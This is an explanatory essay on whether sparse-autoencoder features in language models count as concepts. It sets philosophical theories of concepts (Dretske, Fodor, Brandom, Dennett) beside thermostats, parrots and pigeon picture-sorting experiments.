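# The Detector Objection: Whether a Network Feature That Fires Reliably Is a Concept

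## What the objection says and what a reply must show

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. While it processes a passage, its internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, one list for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each stage of processing. Interpretability researchers search those numbers for patterns that a person can recognise, which they call features. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that becomes active, or "fires", for some inputs and not for others. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes one feature that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another that fires on discussions of neuroscience books and courses. Interpretability researchers often go further and write that the model has a concept of the bridge or of brain science. A concept is what a thinker uses to think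 of something as a thing of some kind, and philosophers disagree about what that takes.

The detector objection targets that further step. A thermostat reliably changes state when a room gets cold, and certain cells in a frog's visual system reliably fire when something fly-like moves past. Few people would say that the thermostat or the cell has a concept of anything. If reliable firing is not enough to give them a concept, it is not enough to give a language model one either.

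### How researchers find a feature

Single neurons make poor candidates for concepts because one neuron usually takes part in many unrelated patterns. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, attribute this to superposition, in which a layer of a network can hold more features than it has neurons if their directions overlap slightly. This causes some interference, since activity along one direction also produces slight activity along its neighbours. The arrangement works because few features matter in any one passage. For example, a text about the Eiffel Tower rarely involves quantum physics as well.

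A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network for pulling the overlapping directions apart. It rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few active features chosen from a very large set. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that the company Anthropic released in March 2024. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the model's activity on one token, a list of $D$ numbers. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes how active each feature $i$ is:

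$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

The product $\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ is large when the activity lies far along the feature's encoder direction. The number $b^{enc}_i$ shifts the threshold, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero, so a feature below its threshold is simply off. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activity from the features that are on:

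$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{dec}_{1} + f_2(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{dec}_{2} + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{dec}_{F} + \mathbf{b}^{dec}$$

Here $F$ is the number of features, and $\mathbf{W}^{dec}_{i}$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

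$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\, \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \|\mathbf{W}^{dec}_{i}\| \,\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with feature activity and is weighted by $\lambda$. Without this penalty, the SAE could copy the activity into its larger set of units without separating anything. The penalty includes the length of each decoder direction because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every decoder direction long, without using fewer features.

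The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

The loss has no term for bridges or neuroscience, or for what the model does next with the activity. It favours features that help reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ with few features active. Researchers label a feature afterwards by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues drew their printed examples from each feature's top 20 texts. The examples for a feature that they label "transit infrastructure" mention a rail bridge, an underwater tunnel, the approaches to bridges and tunnels, an aqueduct and San Francisco's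 Transbay Tube. A reader with only those five examples might have written "crossings" or "places where traffic backs up". The broader label depends on other texts, such as ones about trains.

This difficulty is a general one. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that a set of instances underdetermines the meaning of a concept, because the same instances fit several descriptions. When a person sees an aeroplane in the active region of an image, the network may have detected a shiny tube with horizontal bars. There are also doubts about SAEs themselves. Beckmann and Queloz list reports of SAE features that fail to generalise beyond the data used to find them, split or absorb one another, or reflect statistical artefacts, along with several proposed repairs.

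*What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that interpretability papers use "feature" both for something inside the network and for the property in the world that it tracks. This double use can obscure the difference between a pattern and its label. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. In this report, "feature" always means the vehicle. It remains to be shown whether a feature has content and whether that content matches its label.

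### The argument in premises

The objection runs as follows.

1. The evidence that a feature is a concept of X is that it fires reliably when X is present.
2. Thermostats and some frog cells also respond reliably when something is present.
3. Thermostats and frog cells have no concepts.
4. So reliable firing is not enough to make something a concept, and the evidence in premise 1 does not show that a feature is one.

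The argument works by counterexample, so it needs only one good case. A reader who doubts the frog example can rely on the thermostat alone. Premise 1 is the contestable part as a description of current research, because interpretability researchers also offer other evidence. Templeton and colleagues, for example, set out to show both that the relevant subject is present when a feature is active and that changing the feature's activity changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

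The objection does not show that features are *only* detectors, though this stronger claim often accompanies it. A detector is a state that reliably occurs when a certain property is present, whatever else is true of the state, so a human concept can be a detector too. People think of dogs fairly reliably when dogs are present, and it would be absurd to conclude that they have no concept of a dog because thermostats are also reliable. To show that a feature is only a detector, a critic must name something that concepts require and show that the feature lacks it. That takes evidence about the feature itself, which the comparison with a thermostat does not provide.

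Defenders of features have three ways to answer.

Those who hold that features are concepts can add a condition that features meet and simple devices fail. Beckmann and Queloz report one proposal from recent work on representation: a feature must play a causal role in producing the model's behaviour towards X, and the system must exploit it in a way that explains its success. A thermostat also meets this condition. The bending of its metal strip closes the switch that starts the furnace, and the house stays warm because the bending tracks the temperature. The condition may therefore rule out idle correlations, but it can't show that features are concepts. Any added condition also needs a reason behind it, since "occurs inside a language model" separates features from thermostats perfectly but has nothing to do with concepts.

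They can instead deny premise 3 and allow that thermostats or frogs have very simple concepts. This reply is consistent, but if a thermostat's metal strip is enough for a concept of cold, then finding concepts in a language model is no evidence that the model understands anything.

Defenders can instead claim less. Beckmann and Queloz describe features as functionally analogous to concepts, which leaves room for differences. A defender might also claim only that features are representations. Even that claim can require more than correlation, according to Millière and Buckner (2026) in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field. Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for any activity that correlates with a property of the input, but philosophers generally require that the state carry information about the property, that the system use this information in its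 behaviour, and that the state be capable of error.

### Three views of what a concept is

Which condition is worth adding depends on what concepts are, and here philosophers have long disagreed.

On an informational view, a concept gets its content from a lawful connection between a state of the thinker and something in the world. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) says that a signal carries the information that a thing is F only if the probability that it is F is 1, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and would have been lower without the signal. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if its reading rules out an empty tank. Information in this sense cannot be false, and gauges carry it just as brains do, so Dretske requires more of a concept. It must be a type of internal structure that has acquired, through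 learning, the role of carrying a certain piece of information. When an instance of the structure fails in that role, the result is a false belief.

In *Having Concepts*, Fodor instead says that to have the concept of a dog is to be able to think about dogs *as such*. If dogs are Granny's favourite animals, a person can think about Granny's favourite animals without thinking of them as dogs. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, describes Fodor's wider position, informational atomism, as the view that a concept's content consists entirely in lawful relations between mind and world, and that the concepts single words express have no internal structure. Of the traditional views, this one most easily allows a single feature to count as a concept, because the feature does not need a set of neighbouring concepts to give it content.

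A reply must also explain mistakes. If a fox at dusk sets off the state that dogs set off, the reply must explain why the state means "dog", which makes the fox a mistake, rather than "dog or fox", which doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this the disjunction problem and reports no agreed solution. One objection to Dretske's appeal to learning is that a fox would have set off the state during training too. Fodor's answer is that foxes set off the state only because dogs do, while dogs would set it off even if foxes didn't.

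On an inferential view, a state gets its content from its role in reasoning. Brandom's *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* takes its central idea from Wilfrid Sellars: to grasp a concept is to have practical mastery of the inferences it is involved in. Someone who has the concept red can tell that "this is red" follows from "this is scarlet", supports "this is coloured" and rules out "this is green". So nobody can have just one concept. The main objection to this view concerns which inferences count. If all of them do, then any two people with different beliefs about trees have different concepts of a tree. If only some do, Fodor argues, there must be a principled way to separate the inferences that make up the concept from those that merely happen to be good, and nobody has found one.

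On an ability view, a concept is something a thinker can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the example of telling cats from other things and drawing certain inferences about cats. The whole model would have such an ability, and a feature could at most be part of the machinery behind it. Fodor objects that sorting does not settle which concept the sorter is using. If dogs bark and nothing else does, a person who has the concept of a barker but not of a dog can sort dogs perfectly. Testing unusual cases, such as a silent dog, helps with that example but not with every one. All triangles are closed three-sided figures and vice versa, so no possible case would separate someone who counts angles from someone who counts sides. Any test that only checks where a feature fires has the same limit.

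The objection's conclusion is therefore common ground. All three views require more than reliable firing, and they differ over what is missing.

Räz offers a deliberately undemanding account of concept possession for neural networks, which requires neither consciousness nor mental states. It ties concepts to abilities and divides possession into two parts. A network has a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, when its activation patterns distinguish those things from others. It has the concept's meaning when it also represents some of the concept's inferential relations, for example that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur. Räz finds some evidence for this second part in image classifiers. One network, trained only to label scenes such as airfields and hangars, developed a unit that picks out aeroplanes, and many such units mattered for several kinds of scene.

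A thermostat cannot satisfy even this account, because it sorts cold rooms from warm ones but has nothing that relates cold to winter or to ice. The account's weak point is the step from statistics to inference. An aeroplane unit that raises the score for "hangar" might embody the thought that hangars house aircraft, or it might just reflect that the two appear in the same photographs. Millière and Buckner raise the same doubt about language models, where it remains unclear whether the correlations the models learn amount to inferential roles or only simulate them.

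### What "reliable" means

Premise 1 contains an ambiguity that matters in practice. A feature might be reliable in that it fires whenever X is present, or in that X is present whenever it fires. The first is sensitivity. The second is what interpretability researchers call specificity. (In medicine "specificity" means something else, the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. Statisticians call the interpretability researchers' quantity precision.)

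The two can come far apart when X is rare. Suppose a feature fires on 95% of passages about X and on only 0.1% of other passages, and that one passage in 10,000 is about X. In a million passages the counts, rounded, are these:

| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About X | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not about X | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All passages | 1,095 | 998,905 | 1,000,000 |

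The specificity is 95 out of 1,095, or about 9%. The feature fires on nearly every passage about X and on only 0.1% of the rest, yet more than nine in ten of its firings are on passages about something else. For even half of its firings to be on passages about X, it would have to fire on fewer than one in 10,000 of the other passages. By Dretske's definition, a firing does not carry the information that the passage is about X, though it makes this more than 800 times as likely.

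Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, which can miss the problem completely. If the top 20 texts all happen to be about X, the label X will seem to fit perfectly. To avoid this, Templeton and colleagues sampled roughly 1,000 activations of each of four features, at all strengths, and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well each text fitted the label. Texts with strong activations fitted well, but those with weaker activations fitted less well. The bridge feature, for example, also fires weakly for other bridges and monuments. A feature's specificity therefore depends on how strong an activation must be to count. The four features were also chosen for having simple interpretations, and the samples can't be used to estimate sensitivity because they exclude passages where the feature didn't fire.

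High scores on both measures would not answer the objection, since a good thermostat also scores well on both. Beckmann and Queloz raise a similar worry based on how models are trained. Any system that learns to predict text efficiently will develop internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text, so we should expect to find a close correlate of the bridge whether or not anything in the model is *about* the bridge.

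### Five questions for every case

The cases that follow range from a thermostat to recent language models. The same five questions apply to each.

1. *What exactly makes it fire?* The answer should cover sensitivity and specificity, and it should say which rival descriptions fit the same evidence. A frog's cell that fires for flies and sometimes for bees could be a fly detector that makes mistakes or an accurate detector of something broader.

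2. *Does the system normally use it?* A network can carry information that plays no part in its output. Millière and Buckner describe the standard test, which is to remove the information and see what the system can no longer do. Researchers can also force a feature far above its natural level and watch the behaviour change, but that shows what the feature can do under unusual conditions, and the system may not rely on it otherwise.

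3. *For how many purposes?* The bending of a thermostat's strip has one effect. A concept turns up in thoughts of many kinds: Fodor's examples for the concept of a tree include the thought that this tree is taller than that one, the thought that some trees are deciduous, and the thought that an old woman swallowed a tree.

4. *Can it be mistaken, and can anything correct it?* Misrepresentation requires a standard that makes some firings errors, and many philosophers look for the standard in a history of selection or learning that gave the state its function. Given such a standard, Millière and Buckner propose a test. Suppose a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb. Researchers check whether its internal state registers the subject as plural, change that state to singular, and see whether the right verb appears. If it does, there is reason to think that a false representation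 caused the mistake.

5. *What can the system infer with it?* On Brandom's view this question decides the matter: what supports the application of the concept, what follows from it, and what it rules out. Evidence that two features often fire together is weak here, because "Golden Gate Bridge" and "San Francisco" would fire together in any system that had merely absorbed how often the two names share a page. Better evidence would come from unfamiliar combinations, where past co-occurrence and sound inference lead to different answers.

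## A thermostat, a parrot and pigeons that sort pictures

An old-fashioned room thermostat contains a strip of two metals bonded face to face. One metal expands more than the other as it warms, so the strip curves one way when the room heats up and the other way when it cools. When the room is colder than the dial setting, the strip touches a contact and closes the circuit that runs the furnace. As the room warms, the strip bends away from the contact, which opens the circuit and stops the furnace.

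This strip passes every causal test that researchers apply to features. Its curvature follows the temperature of the room. Removing the strip, a form of ablation, leaves the house unable to hold its temperature. The strip can also be steered, since touching it with a warm finger in a cold room opens the circuit and stops the furnace. That effect fits the label "warm", because the furnace would also be off in a warm room. Passing such tests is therefore not enough to make a state a concept.

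### Where the strip got its job

Dretske's reply depends on how a state came to have its effects. *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) distinguishes two kinds of cause. A triggering cause is the event that comes just before an effect and regularly brings it about, as a drop in temperature starts the furnace. A structuring cause is whatever arranged things so that the trigger has this effect. The thermostat's structuring cause is the work of the people who designed and wired it. They connected the strip to the furnace because the strip's bending indicates the temperature. What the strip indicates therefore helps explain why it controls the furnace, but only because the engineers understood what it indicates.

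*Dretske and the causality of reasons* contrasts the thermostat with Dretske's example of a rat that has learned to press a bar. Suppose that pressing yields food only while a tone sounds. Some state of the rat's brain already occurs whenever the tone does, but at first it has no influence on pressing. Because pressing yields food only when that state is present, training strengthens the link between the state and the movement. By the end, the state causes pressing because it indicated the tone, and no engineer had to know what it indicated. In both cases, the indicator's effect also depends on something else. The furnace starts only if the room is colder than the dial setting, and the rat presses only if it wants food. Dretske calls an indicator a belief only if it came to control behavior through the system's own learning.

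The condition explains why the strip's meaning matters to the engineers and the indicator's meaning matters to the rat, so it is not arbitrary. But it also makes the answer depend entirely on history. Suppose a control box with a dozen sensors tries out connections to the furnace at random, keeps whichever one holds the room steady, and ends up with a temperature strip wired to a switch. A second box leaves the factory with the same wiring. On Dretske's account, the first box has at least met a condition for belief that the second has not, although no test of what the boxes now do could tell them apart. This may not bother someone who accepts that a forged banknote differs from a real one only in its origin, but the account will not satisfy someone who thinks that a concept should make a difference to what a system can do.

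Dretske's condition also excludes any state that evolution wired in advance, and it leaves open whether training a neural network counts as the right kind of learning.

### Dennett's enriched thermostat

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) looks instead at how a state is connected to everything else. He starts from the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The strategy works on people, clams and, in a trivial way, thermostats. One might credit a thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on.

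Dennett then withdraws most of this. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, because the same control mechanism, with different attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, it could believe that *the A is too F*, and nothing in the mechanism determines what A and F are. Its state is about this boiler only in the sense that somebody attached the thermostat to it.

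The thought experiment adds connections one by one, starting with more ways for the device to find out about the temperature. It gets an eye that can pick out people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is. It also gets some knowledge of geography, so it can conclude that it is probably in a cold place if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. Later additions give the device more to do. It chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping around the doors. An eye that could serve all these purposes, rather than only detect shivering, would itself need a vast amount of new machinery.

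Each addition gives the device another way to arrive at the state "the A is too F", or another conclusion to draw from it. Each also makes the device harder to use for another job. The plain thermostat could control a water tank, but a device that looks for shivering people and orders heating oil could not. Eventually only one interpretation of A and F works in practice, though Dennett adds that others are always possible in principle. Dennett is then willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this room, although there is no particular step at which they appear.

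The metal strip bends exactly as it did before, and only the rest of the machine has changed. If Dennett is right, nobody can tell whether a state is a concept by examining only that state and what triggers it.

Jonathan Bennett draws the contrast differently. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he observes that a single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does that one might describe in terms of goals, and that an engineer can describe this mechanism fully without mentioning beliefs or aims. Talk of what the thermostat wants therefore adds nothing. An animal is different, according to *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, because it seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes. "It wanted food and did what it thought would get some" picks out something they share that a physiologist's description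 would miss. The plain thermostat fails both Dennett's test, which depends on how hard it would be to reuse the mechanism elsewhere, and Bennett's, which depends on whether the psychological description groups together events that the mechanical one treats separately.

### The parrot that says "red"

A parrot can be trained to squawk "That's red" when, and only when, something red is in view. Wilfrid Sellars and Brandom use this example to identify what a human observer has that the parrot lacks. Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation to the Arguments*, says both have a reliable differential responsive disposition, a steady tendency to respond differently to different things. Such dispositions are common. A chunk of iron has one, since it rusts in some surroundings and not in others, and so does a land mine. On Sellars's account, observation requires both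 this disposition and the ability to use the response as a move in giving and asking for reasons.

A raspberry shows the difference. A woman and the parrot both look at it, and both produce the sounds "That's red".

The woman can combine this with something else she knows. If the thing is red and is a raspberry, she can conclude that it is ripe and worth eating, though neither fact alone shows that it is ripe. She can also conclude that berries are red without seeing them, for example when a friend on the telephone describes them as scarlet, while the parrot has to have them in front of it. And if somebody else insists that the same berry is green all over, she will conclude that at least one of them is wrong. A parrot with a second squawk for green things has two responses, but they do not contradict each other.

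She can also decline to make a claim she is inclined to make. Sellars tells a story about John, who works in a tie shop and reports colours reliably until the shop installs electric lighting. Under the lamps he keeps calling ties green that turn out to be blue in daylight. John knows that ties don't change colour when they are carried outside, and other people tell him what they see. So he learns to say that a tie "looks green". He is still inclined to say "green", but he no longer endorses the claim. The parrot in the same shop would go on squawking "green". A trainer could teach it to squawk "looks green" under lamps, but it would only have learned another response to another kind of situation, and would still have no reason to doubt the first response.

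Greater accuracy would not help the parrot. Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, imagines a wand that lights up if and only if it points at something "grivey". Its owner discovers that doorknobs and cats are grivey, and that window shades and dogs are not. She can now apply the word with perfect sensitivity and specificity, but she still has no idea what she has found out about the cat, because nothing follows from its being grivey. Brandom calls such a word a label and reserves "description" for classifications that have consequences. Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are only labels, but they become descriptions once someone explains that red means "throw away".

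Someone in the next room who hears the parrot squawk may infer that something red is nearby, just as they might from a photocell's reading. Brandom's point is that the listener makes this inference, not the parrot. Similarly, when a researcher sees a feature fire and concludes that the text is about a bridge, the researcher is making the inference. The researcher still has to find out whether anything in the model makes a similar inference.

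This argument is also a direct reply to Dretske. Brandom holds that learning a response does not make it more than a label. A rat's learned response to a tone is more flexible than an inborn reflex, but that flexibility concerns how the response came about, while whether it describes anything depends on what can be inferred from it.

### Does this demand too much?

In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Brandom (2015) describes giving reasons as a practice in which people keep track of what they and others have committed themselves to, what they are entitled to claim, and which claims exclude one another. If all the yachts in a harbour are sloops, a person who claims that the yacht *John B.* is in the harbour is committed to its being a sloop, whether or not she knows it. Dogs and ten-month-old babies don't keep track of such commitments. If having concepts requires this, they lack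 concepts just as the thermostat does.

Many people find Brandom's view hard to accept. Babies seem to sort things and form expectations well before they can argue about them, and they have to become reasoners somehow. His view makes this transition hard to explain, because it does not let a child acquire concepts one at a time. A dog that digs for a rabbit and then runs round to the other end of the burrow seems to be using one classification in more than one way. Saying that the dog merely labels the rabbit, as the parrot labels the berry, leaves this out.

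Brandom partly concedes the point, saying there is little to gain from fighting over the word "concept". Anyone who wants to include animals, infants or some computer programs may count labels as concepts of a kind, but they shouldn't assume that everything true of descriptive concepts is also true of labels. Likewise, an interpretability researcher who uses "concept" this broadly can say that a model has a concept of the bridge, but can't conclude from this that the model understands claims about the bridge. Wanderer (2008), in *Parrots*, also defends the choice of example against the charge of chauvinism, on the grounds that it is meant to make explicit how people decide whom to treat as a fellow reasoner, not to list what animals lack.

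The concession leaves another difficulty. Brandom allows the consequences of a classification to be practical, as with "throw this box away". But the thermostat's strip also has a practical consequence, because it turns on the furnace. To exclude the thermostat, Brandom has to say that the consequence must follow by inference and not merely by cause. This requires an account of how to recognise an inference in a creature that cannot state one, a problem that animal researchers have had to face.

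### Pigeons and photographs

In *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) trained eleven pigeons to sort colour photographs. Four learned to respond to pictures of trees, three to pictures of water and four to pictures of one particular woman, whom a photographer had followed on and off for about a year. The tree experiment used 1,840 pictures, the water experiment 1,760 and the person experiment 1,600, and half the pictures in each contained the target. Trees appeared near and far, in all four seasons and often half hidden. Water ranged from an aerial view of the Atlantic to small puddles. The target was often off to one side and easy for a casual human viewer to miss.

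In each daily session a bird saw 80 slides, for about 30 seconds each. If the slide contained the target, pecking a key produced food at unpredictable intervals. If it didn't, pecking produced nothing and kept the slide on the screen for longer. The researchers compared how fast the bird pecked at different slides, counting only the pecks before the first delivery of food, because after that the bird could tell from the food that the slide contained the target.

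The important sessions came after about 75 days of training, when the birds saw 80 entirely new pictures on each of ten test days. Herrnstein and colleagues measured success with the index

$$p = \frac{U}{n_{+}\, n_{-}}$$

where $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of pictures with and without the target. $U$ counts the pairs, one picture of each kind, in which the bird pecked faster at the one with the target. With 40 pictures of each kind there are 1,600 pairs. Random pecking would get about half of them the right way round, so $p$ would be 0.5, and perfect sorting would give 1. The average across birds was 0.853 for trees and 0.790 for both water and the woman. In 103 of 108 test sessions the result was clearly better than chance, and the birds did about as well as they had in training sessions that mixed old pictures with new ones.

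Most of the birds correctly treated a green, leafy stalk of celery and a vine on a cement wall as non-trees. In the person experiment, most of them rejected a picture of the woman's husband in her scarf and one of a different woman in her apartment. But at least three of the four wrongly accepted a picture of her child, who sometimes appeared with her in the training pictures. When the researchers chose new pictures that they themselves found hard, nine of the eleven birds fell to around chance.

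A later experiment on pictures of people makes it less likely that the birds were responding to something in the background. Researchers pasted human figures into familiar pictures that had contained none, and pigeons then classed these as pictures of people, according to *Pigeon nidopallium caudolaterale, entopallium, and mesopallium ventrolaterale neural responses during categorisation* (Anderson, Parra and colleagues, 2020).

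Herrnstein and colleagues looked for a visual element common to all the tree pictures and found none. A tree need not be green, leafy or upright, and many things with all three properties are not trees. They concluded that the birds responded to loose clusters of properties, much as people do, and that the simplest way to describe the sorting was to mention what the pictures showed, which is why they used the word "concepts" in their title.

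The experiments rule out the idea that the pigeons had memorised particular slides. They don't answer the detector objection, because a detector also responds to new instances. Brandom's parrot squawks at red things that its trainer never showed it. The pigeons, however, sort a more difficult class. Unlike red things or cold rooms, trees have no obvious measurable physical property in common, so it is natural to suppose that sorting them takes some grasp of what a tree is.

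### Pigeons and paintings

A second set of experiments casts doubt on that supposition. Watanabe, Sakamoto and Wakita (1995), in *Pigeons' discrimination of paintings by Monet and Picasso*, trained pigeons to peck at one painter's works and not at the other's. According to Vokey and Tangen's *Learning an Artist's Style*, each bird trained on ten paintings by each artist until at least 90% of its responses were to the right painter in two consecutive rounds, which took between 6 and 22 rounds. The birds could still tell the painters apart when the researchers removed the colour or blurred the edges, but did worse when the pictures were upside down. They could also distinguish new works by the two painters. Birds that had learned to peck at Monet also tended to peck more at Cézanne than at the cubist Braque.

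Vokey and Tangen set out to discover how little this sorting task requires, though it seems to call for a sophisticated concept if any such task does. They scanned the paintings that Watanabe and colleagues had used and created 20 simulated pigeons. On each trial, a simulated pigeon received a random 100-by-100-pixel patch of a painting as a list $\mathbf{x}$ of 30,000 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. Each simulated pigeon received 200 patches in training, ten from every painting.

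The program first worked out the main patterns along which those 200 patches differed, known as eigenvectors. It then described each patch by how strongly it showed each pattern:

$$\mathbf{p} = \mathbf{U}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

where the columns of $\mathbf{U}$ are the patterns. A very simple classifier learned a weight for each pattern, added up the weighted values and used a cut-off to choose between "Monet" and "Picasso". The first eight or so patterns were enough for nearly all of its success. It reproduced the pigeons' results on grey, blurred, reversed and upside-down pictures. It also put new Monets with Cézanne and new Picassos with Braque, while Delacroix, who belongs to neither school, came out in between.

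Since both steps are linear, they amount to a single weighted sum of the pixel values:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{p} = (\mathbf{U}\mathbf{w}) \cdot \mathbf{x}$$

A single weighted sum and a threshold, applied to raw pixels, can pick out a painter's style in new paintings. Pigeons may do it differently, but this shows that transfer to new instances of a subtle category is weak evidence of anything beyond detection, even together with sensible behaviour on neighbouring cases. The comparison with language models is close, because the encoder of a sparse autoencoder also computes one weighted sum per feature and applies a threshold. The main difference is that its input is the model's activity, which many layers of processing have already shaped, rather than raw pixels. Anything more than detection in a language model has to lie in that earlier processing or in what happens afterwards.

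*Honeybees can discriminate between Monet and Picasso paintings* (2013) extends the pigeon result to an animal with a tiny brain. In *Preference for and Discrimination of Paintings by Mice*, mice needed 31.5 sessions on average to learn to tell apart a first pair of paintings by Kandinsky and Mondrian, but only two to four sessions for the fourth pair. In another experiment in that paper, mice learned to distinguish two sets that each mixed works by Picasso and Renoir, so paintings by the same artist did not all look alike to them. This matters because grouping different things as one kind is an achievement only for an animal that can tell them apart.

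Pigeons do badly, however, when a category has no characteristic look. Herrnstein, Vaughan and colleagues showed them 80 pictures of a closed curve and a dot and rewarded them according to whether the dot was inside the curve. After 49 sessions the birds had not learned to tell the difference. The experimenters then coloured the inside red, a cue that a person who has the concept of being inside something does not need, and darkened it in stages until it matched the background. The birds succeeded after this training, but they could sort new curves only to a limited extent.

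### Tests for creatures without language

Nick Chater and Cecilia Heyes, in *Animal Concepts* (1994), doubt that such experiments can settle whether animals have concepts at all. Psychologists have several theories of human concepts, based on definitions, typical examples or stores of remembered cases, and when they apply these theories they rely on language to identify the concept they are discussing. They can't do this with pigeons, which have no language. The claim that a pigeon has the concept of a tree may then mean only that it sorts the pictures, which is true but adds nothing. If the claim means more, Chater and Heyes ask what more it means and how anyone could test it.

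Colin Allen answers them in *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999) with three conditions. It is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept of X if it systematically tells some Xs from some non-Xs, can detect some of its own mistakes, and can learn to do better because it detects them. The second condition matters most. If "tree" were just whatever the bird sorted as a tree, the bird could never be mistaken from its own point of view. An animal that notices a mistake must have some further understanding of what it is sorting, which it can compare with its first reaction. John in the tie shop has an advanced form of this ability to notice mistakes.

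The pigeons easily meet Allen's first condition, but these experiments give no evidence that they meet the other two. The birds improved, but the feedback came from the food. Vokey and Tangen's classifier also improved by adjusting its weights after each error, and nobody would say that it noticed them. A bird would provide better evidence if it started pecking at a new picture, stopped before anything discouraged it, and then did better on similar pictures. Herrnstein and colleagues recorded one pecking rate for each picture, which would not reveal this even if it happened.

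In *Animal Minds and the Possession of Concepts* (2007), Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels propose different requirements for having a concept. An animal must have stable representations that let it recognise one property in different objects and different properties in one object. What it does with an object must depend partly on something other than the stimulus in front of it. Finally, the concept must belong to at least a minimal network, as red and green belong together as colours. Their chief example is Alex, a grey parrot that the psychologist Irene Pepperberg taught to answer spoken questions. Alex could name either the colour or the shape of the same object, depending on which he was asked for. He did considerably more than the philosophers' imaginary parrot, although Brandom would still ask what Alex could conclude from an object's being red.

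Herrnstein's pigeons meet the part of this standard that concerns recognising one property in many settings. The experiments provide no evidence either way on the rest. Many of the photographs were used in more than one of the three experiments, but each bird took part in only one, so no pigeon had to sort the same picture by trees on one occasion and by water on another. The experiments also did not test whether a bird related trees to a wider kind, such as plants.

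Both proposals are less strict than Brandom's, and less strict than the philosopher Gareth Evans's requirement that a thinker be able to recombine its concepts freely. But they show that Chater and Heyes's challenge has an answer, because experimenters can observe abilities that fall between sorting and speaking.

### The five questions

1. *What exactly makes it fire?* The thermostat's strip responds to its own temperature, which matches the room's unless there is a finger or a patch of sunlight on it. The parrot, by stipulation, responds to red things. With the pigeons it is harder to say. Herrnstein and colleagues left out every picture with a shrub or bush, to avoid arguments over what counts as a tree, so the results fit "tree or bush" as well as "tree". Anderson and colleagues found a different ambiguity when they recorded from single neurons in twelve pigeons sorting seven Monets and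 seven Picassos. In two visual areas, average activity was higher for one painter's works than for the other's. But it was the painter whose works brought food, Picasso for half the birds and Monet for the rest. "Picture worth pecking" describes those responses better than "Picasso" does. The birds saw the same fourteen paintings throughout the recordings, so the responses might also reflect memory for individual pictures.

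2. *Does the system normally use it?* The thermostat clearly does. The parrot's squawk is itself the output, and nothing further in the bird depends on it. Something in the pigeons controls their pecking, but researchers have only a rough idea of what. Anderson and colleagues report earlier work in which damage to one of the two visual areas, the entopallium, left pigeons worse at telling individual pigeons apart and no worse at telling pigeons from other birds. This shows that pigeons need the area for some kinds of sorting. It is too coarse to show that they rely on a particular state for trees or for Monet.

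3. *For how many purposes?* The strip has one, and so does the squawk. In the experiments the pigeons' sorting also had one, which was to get food by pecking a key. Wild pigeons perch in trees and drink water, and a concept of either ought to connect the photographs with those activities. One way to look for wider use is to teach a bird some new response to a few tree pictures and see whether it spreads to the others without further training.

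4. *Can it be mistaken, and can anything correct it?* When a finger warms the strip, the furnace stops in a cold room. That is an error by the standards of the people who installed it, though the strip has bent exactly as its temperature requires, and nothing in the thermostat can put it right. The parrot is in the same position in the tie shop. For the pigeons, Dretske's account supplies a standard from their own history: if the state acquired its control over pecking because it indicated trees, then pecking at a treeless picture is a mistake. The missing bushes make it doubtful that "trees" is the right description of what it indicated. Food can correct the bird, and there is no evidence here that the bird can correct itself.

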